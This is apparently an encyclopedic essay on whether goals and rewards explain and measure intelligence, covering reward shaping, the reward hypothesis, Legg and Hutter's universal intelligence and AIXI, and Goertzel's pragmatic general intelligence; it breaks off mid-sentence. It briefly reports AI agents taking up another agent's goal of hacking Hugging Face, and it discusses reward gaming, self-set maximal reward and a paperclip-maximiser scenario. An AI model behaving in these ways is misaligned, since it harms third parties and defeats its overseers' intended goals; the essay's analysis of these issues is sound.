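# Do goals and rewards explain what intelligent agents do?

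## The question and its terms

In the study of intelligence, a goal is a state of the world that an agent acts to bring about, and a reward is a number that an agent receives after it acts. Most theories of intelligent behaviour use one of these ideas. Economists model people as maximising utility, psychologists train rats with food, and engineers train software on a numerical score. Yet animals, people and AI systems rarely consult an explicit goal or score before they act. Philosophers and scientists therefore disagree about how much goals and rewards explain, and about whether anyone can use them to measure intelligence.

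### A rat in a maze

Take a hungry rat in a maze with two corners. It turns left at the first, right at the second, and finds a piece of cheese. After a few dozen runs it makes no wrong turns.

An observer can say that the rat turns left and then right because the cheese lies that way. This is a goal-directed description because it cites the condition the rat acts to bring about. Another observer might say that eating raises the activity of certain cells in the rat's brain, and that the rat acts to raise it again. This is a reward-directed description because it cites a numerical signal the agent acts to increase. A physiologist might leave out both the goal and the reward and describe the mechanism. Connections between nerve cells, strengthened by earlier runs, make the rat turn left when it sees the first corner and right when it sees the second.

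All three accounts fit every run so far. They come apart when the experimenter changes something. If the rat watches the experimenter carry the cheese to the other side of the maze, an animal that is after the cheese should change its route on the next run, while an animal that runs on triggered turns should go left and right as before. If the experimenter installs a lever that excites the brain cells directly, an animal that acts to increase the signal should abandon the maze for the lever. (Psychologists have run experiments of this family on real rats, and the answer depends partly on how long the rats have trained.)

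The mechanism can still be compatible with the other two accounts. If the connections in the rat's brain include something like a map of the maze with the cheese marked on it, then the mechanism is how the rat has its goal.

### Agents, policies, rewards and utilities

An agent is a system that receives observations from an environment and chooses actions that affect it. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes to measure intelligence by the reward an agent earns across many environments. In its model, the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation $o$ and a reward $r$, the agent responds with an action $a$, and these accumulate into a history $o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2 a_2 \dots$ The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action given the history so far, where $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the probability of action $a$ after history $h$. The trained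 rat's policy gives a left turn at the first corner a probability close to 1.

Every agent has a policy in this sense, whether or not anyone wrote it down and regardless of how the agent works internally. Legg and Hutter let $\pi$ be a program that prints the digits of $\sqrt{e}$, or a human who pushes buttons on a keyboard.

Legg and Hutter argue that building a goal into an agent would limit it to that goal, and that explaining a new goal in words fails even with a dog or a cat. They instead add a channel that carries a reward, a single number for how good the agent's present situation is, and they define the agent's goal as maximising that number. Every agent then has the same goal in a narrow sense, but in a broader sense the goal varies with the environment, because one environment rewards solving a puzzle and another rewards winning a game.

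Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a stream of rewards is worth $\gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$, and an agent maximises reward if its policy makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents on rewards, often use the word "goal" to mean this maximisation, though a rat can reach a goal such as a piece of cheese without maximising anything. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) criticises this use of the word as limiting.

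A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Unlike a reward, it need not reach the agent. An economist can write down a shopper's utility function without the shopper knowing about it. The particular numbers have no meaning in themselves. Suppose that for the rat, cheese has utility 1, an empty corner 0 and a mild shock −2. Multiplying each number by 5 and adding 5 gives 10, 5 and −5. On the old scale, an even gamble between cheese and shock is worth −0.5, less than the empty corner's 0. On the new scale, it is worth 2.5, still less than the empty corner's 5. The ranking of all other gambles also stays the same. Abel and Ho (2026) conclude in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that utilities and rewards are a kind of notation, which has meaning only through the preferences it refers to.

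### Turning a goal into a reward

The simplest way to translate a goal into a reward is to give 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the maze, the rat gets 1 on the step that brings it to the cheese, which ends the run, and 0 on every other step. An agent that maximises this reward will reach the cheese if it can.

But the translation requires choices that the goal leaves open. Suppose a long corridor leads to the cheese in exactly 10 steps, while a passage with a swinging door takes 2 steps if the door is open and 20 if it is shut, with even odds. Without discounting, the routes tie, since each earns 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the corridor is worth $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$ and the passage about $(0.90 + 0.36)/2 = 0.63$, so a maximiser takes the passage. A designer could also encourage haste by subtracting 1 from the agent's reward for every step. Then the corridor's steps total $-10$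 and the passage's average $-11$, so a maximiser takes the corridor. All three schemes are fair translations of "reach the cheese", but they rank the routes differently.

Rewarding progress creates a different problem. Abel and Ho discuss a runner who is training for a marathon time and rewards herself whenever she improves on the day before. If she loses nothing for getting slower, her best policy is to slow down and speed up again forever. Similarly, a rat that got a crumb for every step towards the cheese, and lost nothing for steps away, would do best to pace back and forth. Ng and colleagues solved this problem in 1999 by giving each position $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and making the bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ equal to $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. The agent then gains nothing by going in circles, and the best policy is the same as without the bonus.

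Some goals can't be expressed as a reward that depends only on where the agent is and what it does there. Suppose a trainer wants the rat to turn the same way at both corners, and accepts either left-left or right-right. (Assume that the rat reaches the second corner whatever it does at the first.) Let $L_2$ and $R_2$ be the rewards for turning left and right at the second corner. For left-left to beat left-right, $L_2$ must exceed $R_2$, but for right-right to beat right-left, $R_2$ must exceed $L_2$, so no pair of numbers works. Abel and Ho restate a more general theorem from 2021 that, in any finite environment of this type, there is some division of policies into good and bad that no such reward function can express. The limit applies only to this format of reward, since a trainer who remembers the first turn can reward the second for matching it.

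Other limits concern the preferences themselves. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, a founding idea of reinforcement learning, holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of one number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin, Abel and colleagues, 2022) shows that this holds only if an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms of standard utility theory and a fifth that governs how delay affects value. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) discusses what these axioms rule out. One axiom, completeness, requires the agent to rank any two outcomes or be indifferent between them, which excludes a person who finds happiness and justice incomparable. Another, independence, requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when both are mixed with the same third gamble. Many people violate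 it in the Allais paradox, where they accept a lower expected payout for certainty in one pair of gambles but choose the higher expected payout in another pair that differs only by a shared component.

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who defend a single reward, hold that one number can represent weighted mixtures of objectives and an aversion to risk, a claim that *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) reports and then disputes. They are right about ordinary caution, since an agent that values the tenth piece of cheese less than the first will avoid some gambles and still obey every axiom. This doesn't account for the Allais choices, which violate the axioms. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto ask whether a single number is an adequate notion of a goal and answer "maybe not", but add that it is surprisingly flexible. That seems about right. Reducing a rat's interest in cheese to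 one number loses very little, but doing the same for a person torn between a career and a friendship assumes a fixed rate of exchange between the two that the person may never have had.

### Four claims in one sentence

"The rat is after the cheese" can carry at least four claims, and arguments about goals often slide from one to another.

- **Representation:** the rat has an internal state that stands for the cheese and steers what it does.
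- **Prediction:** an observer who assumes that the rat is after the cheese will predict its turns well.
- **Training:** reward shaped the rat's policy, in its own lifetime or through natural selection.
- **Scoring:** an examiner can grade the rat by how often, or how quickly, it reaches the cheese.

Representation is a claim about what is inside the agent, and training is a claim about its past. Scoring is about the examiner, who needs only the agent's behaviour to grade it. Prediction depends on both the observer, who chooses the description, and the rat, whose behaviour determines whether the predictions are correct.

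A system can be scored even if it was never trained on reward and represents no goal, as Legg and Hutter's measure does with the program that prints the digits of $\sqrt{e}$. Predicting a system's behavior from a goal requires somewhat more of the system, but perhaps not much. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that an observer can credit a rock with the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A thermostat is a better example. In *Rich Sutton*, his notes on an essay by Sutton, Matuschak contrasts two people who deal with the same thermostat for different purposes. The resident of a house does well to think of it as trying to keep a temperature, while the technician has to think about its parts.

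Language models are AI systems that learn to continue text. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) counts a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. By that standard, a model that has only learned to match human writing has no goal. But if it is given a text about a person with a goal, it will continue with roughly what such a person would have written. An observer could then predict the output from that goal, even though the model was never rewarded for reaching it.

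Representation is the most demanding of the four. Abel and Ho look for a goal that directs behaviour rationally and combines with other goals and with new knowledge. In their example, which also involves a rat, the rat sometimes wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and at other times the big cheese and a small pink one. It has learned the best route for each pair. An average of the two routes might take it straight to the big cheese, past both of the small ones. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals first and then work out a new route. If it managed this at the first attempt, that would be good evidence of a stored goal, because stored routes alone would not have been enough. The evidence still would not show exactly which goal the rat had (cheese, this cheese, or cheese before dark), and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that researchers who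 look inside an AI system instead of watching what it does face the same difficulty.

The distinctions help with an old objection, that software has no goals and that any goal belongs to the human operator. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, answers it with an incident from July 2026, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face after another AI agent, not a human, supplied it. This is a fair reply to the claim about the operator. The incident is also evidence that knowing an agent's goal helps predict its behavior, since anyone who knew this goal could have foreseen much of what the agents did. It does not establish what inside the agents represented the goal, or whether anything did.

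### What an idealisation has to do

People who describe a rat as maximising its food intake usually know that this is not strictly true. They are idealising, which Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, defines as intentionally introducing distortion into a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists fully rational agents and frictionless planes among the standard examples of idealisation.

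Physicists idealize a pendulum by assuming that its weight is a single point, its string has no mass, no air slows it down, and it swings through a small angle. From these assumptions they derive a period of $2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$, where $L$ is the length of the string and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a string of one metre, the period is 2.0 seconds. No such pendulum exists, but the formula is useful because physicists know how large its error is under different conditions. A real pendulum that starts 20 degrees from the vertical has a period less than 1% longer than the formula predicts, and one that starts at 90 degrees has a period about 18% longer.

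The encyclopedia reports the philosopher Laymon's condition that the closer a real system comes to the ideal, the closer its behaviour must come to the ideal behaviour. When this condition holds, scientists can apply the model's conclusions to the world. It doesn't always hold, and some idealisations can't be removed because the model doesn't work without them. Luo and Chua (2026) argue that philosophers have set the standard for checking idealisations too high, and that physicists in practice also justify them by looser comparisons within a model, between models and through measurement.

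The claim that a rat maximises its food needs the same kind of evidence. Real rats also pause, sniff the walls and turn back. The description would be useful if it predicted what the rat does in a maze it has never seen, and if the errors shrank as the rat grew hungrier or learned the layout. It would be more useful if we could identify which omitted factors, such as limited memory, habit or fear of open spaces, would remove the remaining errors when added. An observer who instead revises the goal after every surprise, for example by deciding that the rat also wanted to look at the wall, can fit any behaviour without predicting it.

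### Explanation and measurement

There are two questions about goals and rewards, one about explanation and one about measurement. The first is whether a description of an agent's goals or rewards that predicts its behaviour also identifies something in the agent that produces the behaviour, or is only a convenient summary of it. The second is whether success at goals, or reward summed over many tasks, measures how intelligent an agent is. The answers can differ. For example, a student's marks may be a sound measure of what she knows even if she has never cared about marks.

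Silver and his co-authors take the boldest position on explanation, holding that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. The philosopher Daniel Dennett treats goals as part of a strategy for predicting a system, in which the observer assumes that the system has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. Some critics deny that intelligent behaviour needs a goal.

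Legg and Hutter measure intelligence by averaging an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel uses goals and rewards as hypothetical tests, which an agent can pass or fail without ever having had the goal. Wang, in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, rejects performance as the standard and looks at whether and how a system's behaviour changes as its experience grows. A program could solve a problem better than any person and still do badly by that standard if it would have solved the problem the same way on its first day.

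## Intelligence as reward earned across many environments

It is hard to find one test for both a rat and a chess program, because they can't follow the same instructions or perceive the same things. Psychologists test animals without instructions by rewarding the behaviour they want with food and observing how quickly the animal learns it.

Legg and Hutter do the same for machines, and this is the best argument for reward as a common measure. An examiner who gives rewards doesn't need to explain the task or look inside the agent. The examiner also doesn't have to decide beforehand whether intelligence consists of memory, planning or language, because any ability that helps the agent will raise its total reward. Rewards are numbers, so results from a maze and a board game can go on one scale. The drawback, which animal psychologists know well, is that a low score may mean either that the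 agent couldn't solve the task or that it never worked out what the task was.

### From a definition to a formula

After surveying definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, Legg and Hutter settled on their own informal definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". They then expressed each part of this definition mathematically.

The goals come from the loop in which the agent acts and receives observations and rewards. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent earns a reward if it correctly guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess 1, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased towards heads, a good agent will notice after some rounds and switch to 2.

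The ability to achieve a goal becomes the expected total reward. Here Legg and Hutter had to decide how to compare early rewards with late ones. An agent that discounts with $\gamma = 0.95$ hardly looks more than 20 steps ahead, and whatever discount factor they chose, some task would require a longer view. So they dropped the discount factor and instead admitted only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. If $r_i$ is the reward in round $i$, then the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ is

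$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1.$$

They take the wide range of environments to be every environment whose response probabilities a computer program could calculate. This includes games of chance, because a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss even though it can't predict the toss.

There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all count equally in an average. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because, they argue, intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. On an IQ test, for example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. A polynomial of degree four also fits these numbers and gives 58 next, but the examiner would mark 58 wrong.

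To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has a low $K$ because a short loop prints it. A trillion random digits almost certainly have a very high $K$, because no program much shorter than the digits themselves will print them. The $K$ of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes how it responds. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so its weight is $2^{-K(\mu)}$. The universal intelligence of an agent is then the weighted sum of what it earns:

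$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where $E$ is the set of all the environments that meet these conditions.

Legg and Hutter check the formula against cases where most people would agree on the ranking. One is a playground slide. In round $k$, an agent at the bottom can rest for a reward of $2^{-k-4}$ or climb for no reward. If it climbs, it slides down in the next round and earns $2^{-(k+1)}$. An agent that looks only one step ahead always rests and collects 1/16 in total, while an agent that looks two steps ahead climbs whenever it can and collects 1/3. The slide has a short program, so this difference has a large weight in the score. By contrast, the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so playing it superbly adds little to the score, and Deep Blue earns little in the many simpler environments where a table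 of past rewards would be enough to do well.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, with prior probability $2^{-K}$. It lowers the probability of hypotheses that predict its observations and rewards badly. Before each action it considers every possible future under every remaining hypothesis and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It scores highest because its prior probabilities are the same as the weights in the measure. No computer can run it, since no program can calculate $K$ in general. AIXI can also fail in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty \$10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" at each. He hands over the note whenever the player says yes, except that he shoots any player who says yes in the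 thirteenth round. An intelligent player will have learned to say yes and so dies, while a player who hasn't spotted the pattern might survive by saying no. Averaging over many environments keeps this kind of luck from deciding the score.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) point out that environments that lists describe compactly would get more weight in Lisp, a programming language designed around lists, while environments with logical rules would get more weight in a language designed around logic. Theorists fix the language by choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

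This choice of machine usually matters little for the complexity of a string. Any such machine can run a translator for any other, so changing machines adds at most the translator's length to $K$, however long the string is. But the measure of intelligence uses $K$ as an exponent, so a 10-bit translator could change an environment's weight by a factor of up to $2^{10}$, or about a thousand.

Changing the complexity of environments by even one bit can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities $K$ of 2, 3 and 5 bits on the first machine. On a second machine, the complexities are 3, 2 and 5.

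| Environment | Weight, first machine | Weight, second machine | Agent one earns | Agent two earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| C | 1/32 | 1/32 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

On the first machine, agent one scores $0.225 + 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.275$ and agent two about 0.266, so agent one is more intelligent. On the second, agent one scores 0.1875 and agent two about 0.316, so the ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed what it does in any environment.

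Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be arbitrarily large. For example, an AIXI that uses an ordinary reference machine might start by going left. One possible environment always gives zero reward to agents that start by going left and always gives the maximum reward to all other agents. Some reference machine assigns this environment 99% of the weight. If the examiner uses that machine, this AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts by going right scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the highest possible.

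They get a similar result by changing AIXI's machine instead of the examiner's. On a suitably chosen machine, AIXI starts out nearly certain that any departure from some fixed policy will end all reward forever. As long as the policy earns something, AIXI sticks to it and so never finds out that this belief is false. This is why action is more sensitive to the choice of machine than prediction is. An agent that only predicts the next digit sees the true digit each time, so a bad choice of machine causes only a limited number of extra errors, whereas an agent that acts sees only the results of what it does and may never correct a false belief about the alternatives.

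Leike and Hutter proved that no agent earns at least as much as another in every computable environment and more in some. An agent that did would rank above the other on every machine. But whenever two agents earn different amounts in some environment, they must at some point choose differently, and there is always an environment that rewards the choice made there by the agent that earned less and punishes the other choice.

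Legg and Hutter had conceded in 2007 that changing the machine can alter the relative intelligence of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents as long as the machine was simple. It is hard to say which machines are simple without already having one to judge by. Müller tried to find a natural machine from how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the distribution he sought doesn't exist. Another proposal is to require a short translator between the chosen machine and some standard one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard. A short translator may not give much protection either. By Leike and Hutter's figures, the machine that makes AIXI follow a fixed policy can run the ordinary machine's programs with about 7 extra bits, if the policy only has to earn more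 than 0.01 for AIXI to keep following it.

Legg and Veness tried an experimental approach in 2011. They generated random programs in BF, a language with eight symbols, to which they added a ninth for random values, and used each program as an environment. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, so short programs automatically got more weight. They tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In runs of 100,000 rounds, the agents finished in the expected order, from one that acted at random up to MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. In shorter runs MC-AIXI ranked lower because it learned slowly. The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape or reversed the order of its outputs. This is useful evidence that one reasonable machine gives reasonable results, though they called it a single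 data point. Small changes to BF are also a mild test compared with the machines that Leike and Hutter later constructed.

Another reply is to accept that the measure depends on the choice of reference machine. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that this could be an advantage, since there are many kinds of intelligence. Someone who wants to measure intelligence at chess could choose a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs. Legg and Veness similarly propose that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world, so that the weight of each challenge reflects how often agents meet it. This seems to be the best reply, but it gives up part of Legg and Hutter's original aim, which was a measure that did not depend on anyone's culture or values. Choosing a machine because it resembles our world involves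 a judgement about which tasks matter.

### Where the reward comes from

Legg and Hutter concede that the universe has no notion of reward for particular agents. When a person touches a hot stove, their own nervous system produces the pain in response to the heat. But if reward came from inside the agent, an agent with full control over it could set it to the maximum and do nothing else, which they compare to a person taking drugs. They say a more accurate model would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that rewards the agent based on the state of the environment. For their purposes, they treat the goal system as part of the environment.

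This answer works for measurement, because an examiner can act as the goal system. It works less well for explanation. No examiner pays a wild rat, so anyone who says that it maximises reward has to find the goal system somewhere in the rat, or else treat the reward as the observer's own bookkeeping. (Goertzel also objects to reward that comes from outside the agent.)

Because the measure relies on rewards from outside the agent, it can give every agent that ignores reward a score of exactly zero. Alexander and Hutter extend the measure to punishments, which are negative rewards, so every environment has a mirror image that gives $-r$ wherever the original gives $r$. They consider reference machines on which an environment and its mirror image always have the same complexity, and show how to construct one by starting each program with a keyword that fixes the sign of its rewards. On these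 machines, an environment and its mirror image have equal weights, so the rewards of an agent that ignores reward cancel out. For example, an agent that always turns left might earn 0.8 in some maze. In the maze's mirror image, it sees the same walls, turns left again and earns −0.8.

Zero seems like the right score for an agent that always turns left. Without the symmetry, it could score well by luck, if the machine happened to give more weight to environments that reward left turns. But most people would call an agent intelligent if it could find the cheese in any maze, however complicated, even if it never looked at its reward. This agent also scores zero, because for every maze that rewards it for finding the cheese, an equally weighted maze penalises it by the same amount.

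Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is for. An examiner who wants to know whether an agent can take on any goal that others set should give the cheese-finder zero, since it can take on none. But it would be misleading to treat that zero as showing that the agent can't learn, remember or plan, just as a bored student's blank exam paper doesn't show that the student knows nothing. Alexander and Hutter discuss taking the absolute value of the score, which would give credit to an agent that reliably seeks punishment, much as we might credit a student who gets every true-or-false question wrong. The cheese-finder's score would still be zero.

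### What reward can produce

We can use reward to measure intelligence without assuming that reward produced it. Sutton and his colleagues go further, in two steps. The first is Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that a single reward can express any goal. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates it to 2004, and Abel and colleagues count it among three dogmas that have shaped reinforcement learning.

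The second step is *Reward is Enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021), which argues that agents have their abilities because those abilities serve reward. Its example is a squirrel whose reward is to be less hungry. To get that reward, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, decide where to bury them, remember where they are, and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. Perception, planning, memory and social intelligence would then all serve one reward. Silver and his colleagues argue that this explains why an animal has an ability as well as what the ability does. A theory of vision can describe how an animal distinguishes crocodiles from logs, but the animal needs to do so to avoid being eaten.

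*Reward is Enough* also proposes that even a very simple reward could lead an agent to develop many abilities if the environment is rich enough. Suppose an agent gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn about tides, invent tools, persuade people to help, and eventually set up a company. McGill University lecture slides on the paper give the Go program AlphaGo as a real case. Earlier researchers had worked on separate parts of the game, such as recognising shapes, searching for local tactics and playing endgames. AlphaGo's only goal was to win as many games as possible, and it became good at all of these together.

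Taken strictly, part of the argument is nearly a truism. If collecting the most pebbles requires understanding tides, then an agent that collects the most pebbles understands tides. The substantive question is whether any feasible learning method would produce that understanding from the reward alone. The slides leave this open as the challenge for researchers. They also say that most environments in reinforcement learning research are not rich enough for the hypothesis to apply, although the natural world is.

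The thesis is only that reward is sufficient, so language models, which acquired much of their ability by learning to predict text, are not a counterexample. They do weaken the case that reward is the best explanation of why a system has an ability. The slides, from the university where Precup teaches, have the subtitle "Maybe better: Interaction + Goals are enough", which is more cautious because it doesn't say that the goals must take the form of a reward. In a conversation published as AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), Sutton also describes intelligence in terms of goals, as the computational part of the ability to achieve them.

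The main published reply is *Scalar reward is not enough*, by Vamplew and colleagues. They accept that a single reward could produce knowledge, learning, imitation and a basic form of language. Their objection is that intelligent agents have several objectives at once, and that adding these up into one number loses something. Suppose that a rat can choose among three routes. The first scores 10 for food and 0 for safety, the second 0 for food and 10 for safety, and the third 4 for each. If the reward is a weighted average of food and safety, then the better of the first two routes always gets at least 5, and the third always gets 4. No choice of weights will make the rat take the balanced route, even though a sensible rat might prefer it. (A trainer could bring it about by paying the smaller of the two scores. That is still one number, so the example counts against weighted averages more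 than against single rewards in general.)

Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger argument about adapting when needs change. If a rat keeps separate records of where it found food and where it found water, it can switch to the water route the first time it is thirsty. If it has recorded only a combined total for each route, it can't tell how much of the total came from water, and has to learn again. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a single reward might still produce an agent that keeps separate records. They point out that natural selection, which in effect has the single objective of reproduction, produced animals with many drives. But they think it more practical to build in separate objectives from the start.

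They also look for a single reward in the brain and don't find one. The obvious candidate is dopamine, a chemical that nerve cells release when something turns out better than expected. A fully expected reward releases none, so dopamine seems to signal an error in prediction rather than the reward itself. A region at the front of the brain may represent the value of different goods on something like a common scale, but those values change, so that food is worth more to a hungry animal and drink to a thirsty one. This is weaker evidence against a single reward than it looks, because hunger is part of the animal's situation and a single reward can depend on the situation. In the original paper, for example, a nut gives no reward to a squirrel that is already full.

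In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) rejects the thesis more broadly. He traces it to the economists' picture of people as pure maximisers and to radical behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by its history of reinforcement without appeal to inner states. The comparison is partly fair, because all three use a single quantity to explain very different kinds of behaviour. But Silver and his colleagues accept inner states. The squirrel in their example has a memory and makes plans, and reward is meant to explain why it has these abilities.

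Vamplew and colleagues also see a danger in the pebble collector. They compare it to the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligent machine that enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. An agent that learned to persuade people and run companies to get pebbles would have no reason to stop when people wanted to use the beach. They also complain that the squirrel example gives engineers little guidance. Someone building an artificial squirrel would learn from it that the reward should represent something like survival, but would still have to find out which signals in a real squirrel do this, and how they change when the squirrel is cold, frightened or full.

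## Goals and rewards as hypothetical tests

Someone building an artificial squirrel needs to know what rewards a real one, but this isn't necessary for measuring a squirrel's intelligence. To measure it, we can ask how well the squirrel would do if an examiner set it various goals and rewarded it for reaching them. The squirrel might do well on such tests even if it never has those goals in ordinary life.

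Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposes to measure intelligence by using goals and rewards as hypothetical tests. He gives a mathematical form to his informal 1993 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment, which *Intelligence, Mind* restates. Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2014) give the argument at greater length in *A Formal Model of Intelligent Agents*. They grant that real agents "don't normally operate in terms of explicit goals and rewards", which they regard as abstractions people use to think about agents. But they think one can still ask how an agent would perform if it were trying to achieve a given goal.

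### Reward as part of the test

In Legg and Hutter's model, reward comes from outside the agent. Goertzel and colleagues find this psychologically unrealistic, because people often define their own goals. A mathematician who wants to prove interesting theorems decides for herself which ones are interesting, and nobody else can tell her when she has succeeded. Their other examples are true love and world peace, though world peace is a weaker example because other people would notice it. People also do many intelligent things without an explicit goal, such as making up a pun while they wait for a bus.

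The model could survive if the reward came from inside the brain, with one part doing the thinking and a separate part producing the reward. The mathematician's theorems would then be an indirect route to some basic goal. She might want them because they win admiration, which the separate part of her brain rewards. This argument resembles the separate goal system that Legg and Hutter describe. Goertzel and colleagues call it "neo-Freudian" and reject it because a general definition of intelligence shouldn't depend on strong assumptions about what is inside an agent. This seems right. Otherwise we would have to find out whether the brain has such a part before we could call a mathematician intelligent, and an alien mathematician without one wouldn't count as intelligent.

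They therefore treat external reward as part of a test, not as a hypothesis about an agent's architecture (its internal parts and how they work together). Similarly, when an engineer rates a bridge for 40-tonne lorries, the rating means that the bridge would hold such a lorry, whether or not one ever crosses. It doesn't imply that lorries play any part in how the bridge stands up.

Separating the test from the architecture also limits what a score can explain. Suppose two people would do equally well at any goal an examiner set them, but one spends her life on number theory and the other on roses. Their equal scores neither explain nor predict this difference, because the scores only measure how well each would pursue somebody else's goals. Nor does a high score show that an agent has goals of its own. Some agents do have them in a literal sense. CogPrime, an AI system that Goertzel and colleagues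 designed, stores its goals explicitly as items in its memory. Goertzel and colleagues note that a designer has to think about how a system represents its goals, whereas their measure is based on an external view of the system.

### Why not just look at achievements?

Goertzel and colleagues argue that judging an agent by what it has actually achieved also requires hypotheticals. Suppose a farmer brings in a record harvest, partly because of the rain. To find out how much of the credit belongs to her, we have to ask what the field would have yielded without her. The standard models of causation rely on questions like this, so Goertzel and colleagues conclude that nobody can assess intelligence without considering situations that never happened. They admit that their approach may seem artificial, but add that putting a number on intelligence is already artificial.

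This argument works against anyone who rejects all hypotheticals, but it doesn't show that they are all equally reliable. We can estimate the harvest without the farmer by looking at a neglected field next door that had the same rain. But we may have nothing comparable for estimating how well she would prove theorems if someone rewarded her for it. The measure requires answers to many hypotheticals as remote as that one.

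### Pragmatic general intelligence

The formal version adds goals to Legg and Hutter's loop of observations, rewards and actions. A goal is a function $g$ that takes a finite history of the agent's interactions with its environment and returns a number from 0 to 1. For example, it might return 1 for a history that ends with the rat at the cheese. The environment sends the agent a symbol for the goal, and the goal function determines the agent's reward. The agent may not know what the symbol means. A dog that hears "fetch" for the first time has to work out the meaning from what else it sees and hears.

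Suppose the environment $\mu$ gives the agent $\pi$ the goal $g$ from time $t_1$ to time $t_2$, and call this interval $T$. The agent's expected goal-achievement is

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T} = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=t_1}^{t_2} r_i\right).$$

Pragmatic general intelligence is a weighted sum of this quantity over environments, goals and intervals:

$$\Pi(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\,g,\,T} \nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$$

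Here $\nu(\mu)$ is the weight of the environment. The weight of a goal, $\gamma(g,\mu)$, depends on the environment, so finding water can count for more in a desert than beside a lake. The factor $\tau$ is 1 if the interval is a sensible length for judging the goal and 0 otherwise. Ten minutes might be enough for finding cheese but not for proving a theorem.

If the weights on goals and environments both halve with each extra bit of program length, this measure reduces to Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. An examiner can instead choose weights that reflect the kind of world an agent lives in, which can change which agents do well. AIXI would still approach the highest possible score over a long enough history, because it would learn from experience which goals and environments are common. But if early rewards count for much more than later ones, AIXI could do far worse than an agent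 that starts out with the right knowledge. A foal, which can stand within hours of birth, has this kind of advantage over an agent that must first learn about gravity.

Legg and Hutter's measure also allows some choice of weights, through the reference machine. Goertzel and colleagues doubt that this is equivalent to their approach, because weights that depend on program length fall exponentially while theirs can fall at any rate, but they leave the mathematical question open. Legg and Hutter's weights guarantee a finite total, while other weights may not. Someone also has to specify the weights for the everyday human world. Goertzel and colleagues sketch one way to do this, weighting a situation by how easily one member of a society could communicate it to another, whether in words, by demonstration or by acting it out. A kitchen fire would then get a large weight, and the exact arrangement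 of the molecules in its smoke a very small one.

Pragmatic general intelligence takes no account of effort. A second measure, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, divides achievement by the computation that the agent uses:

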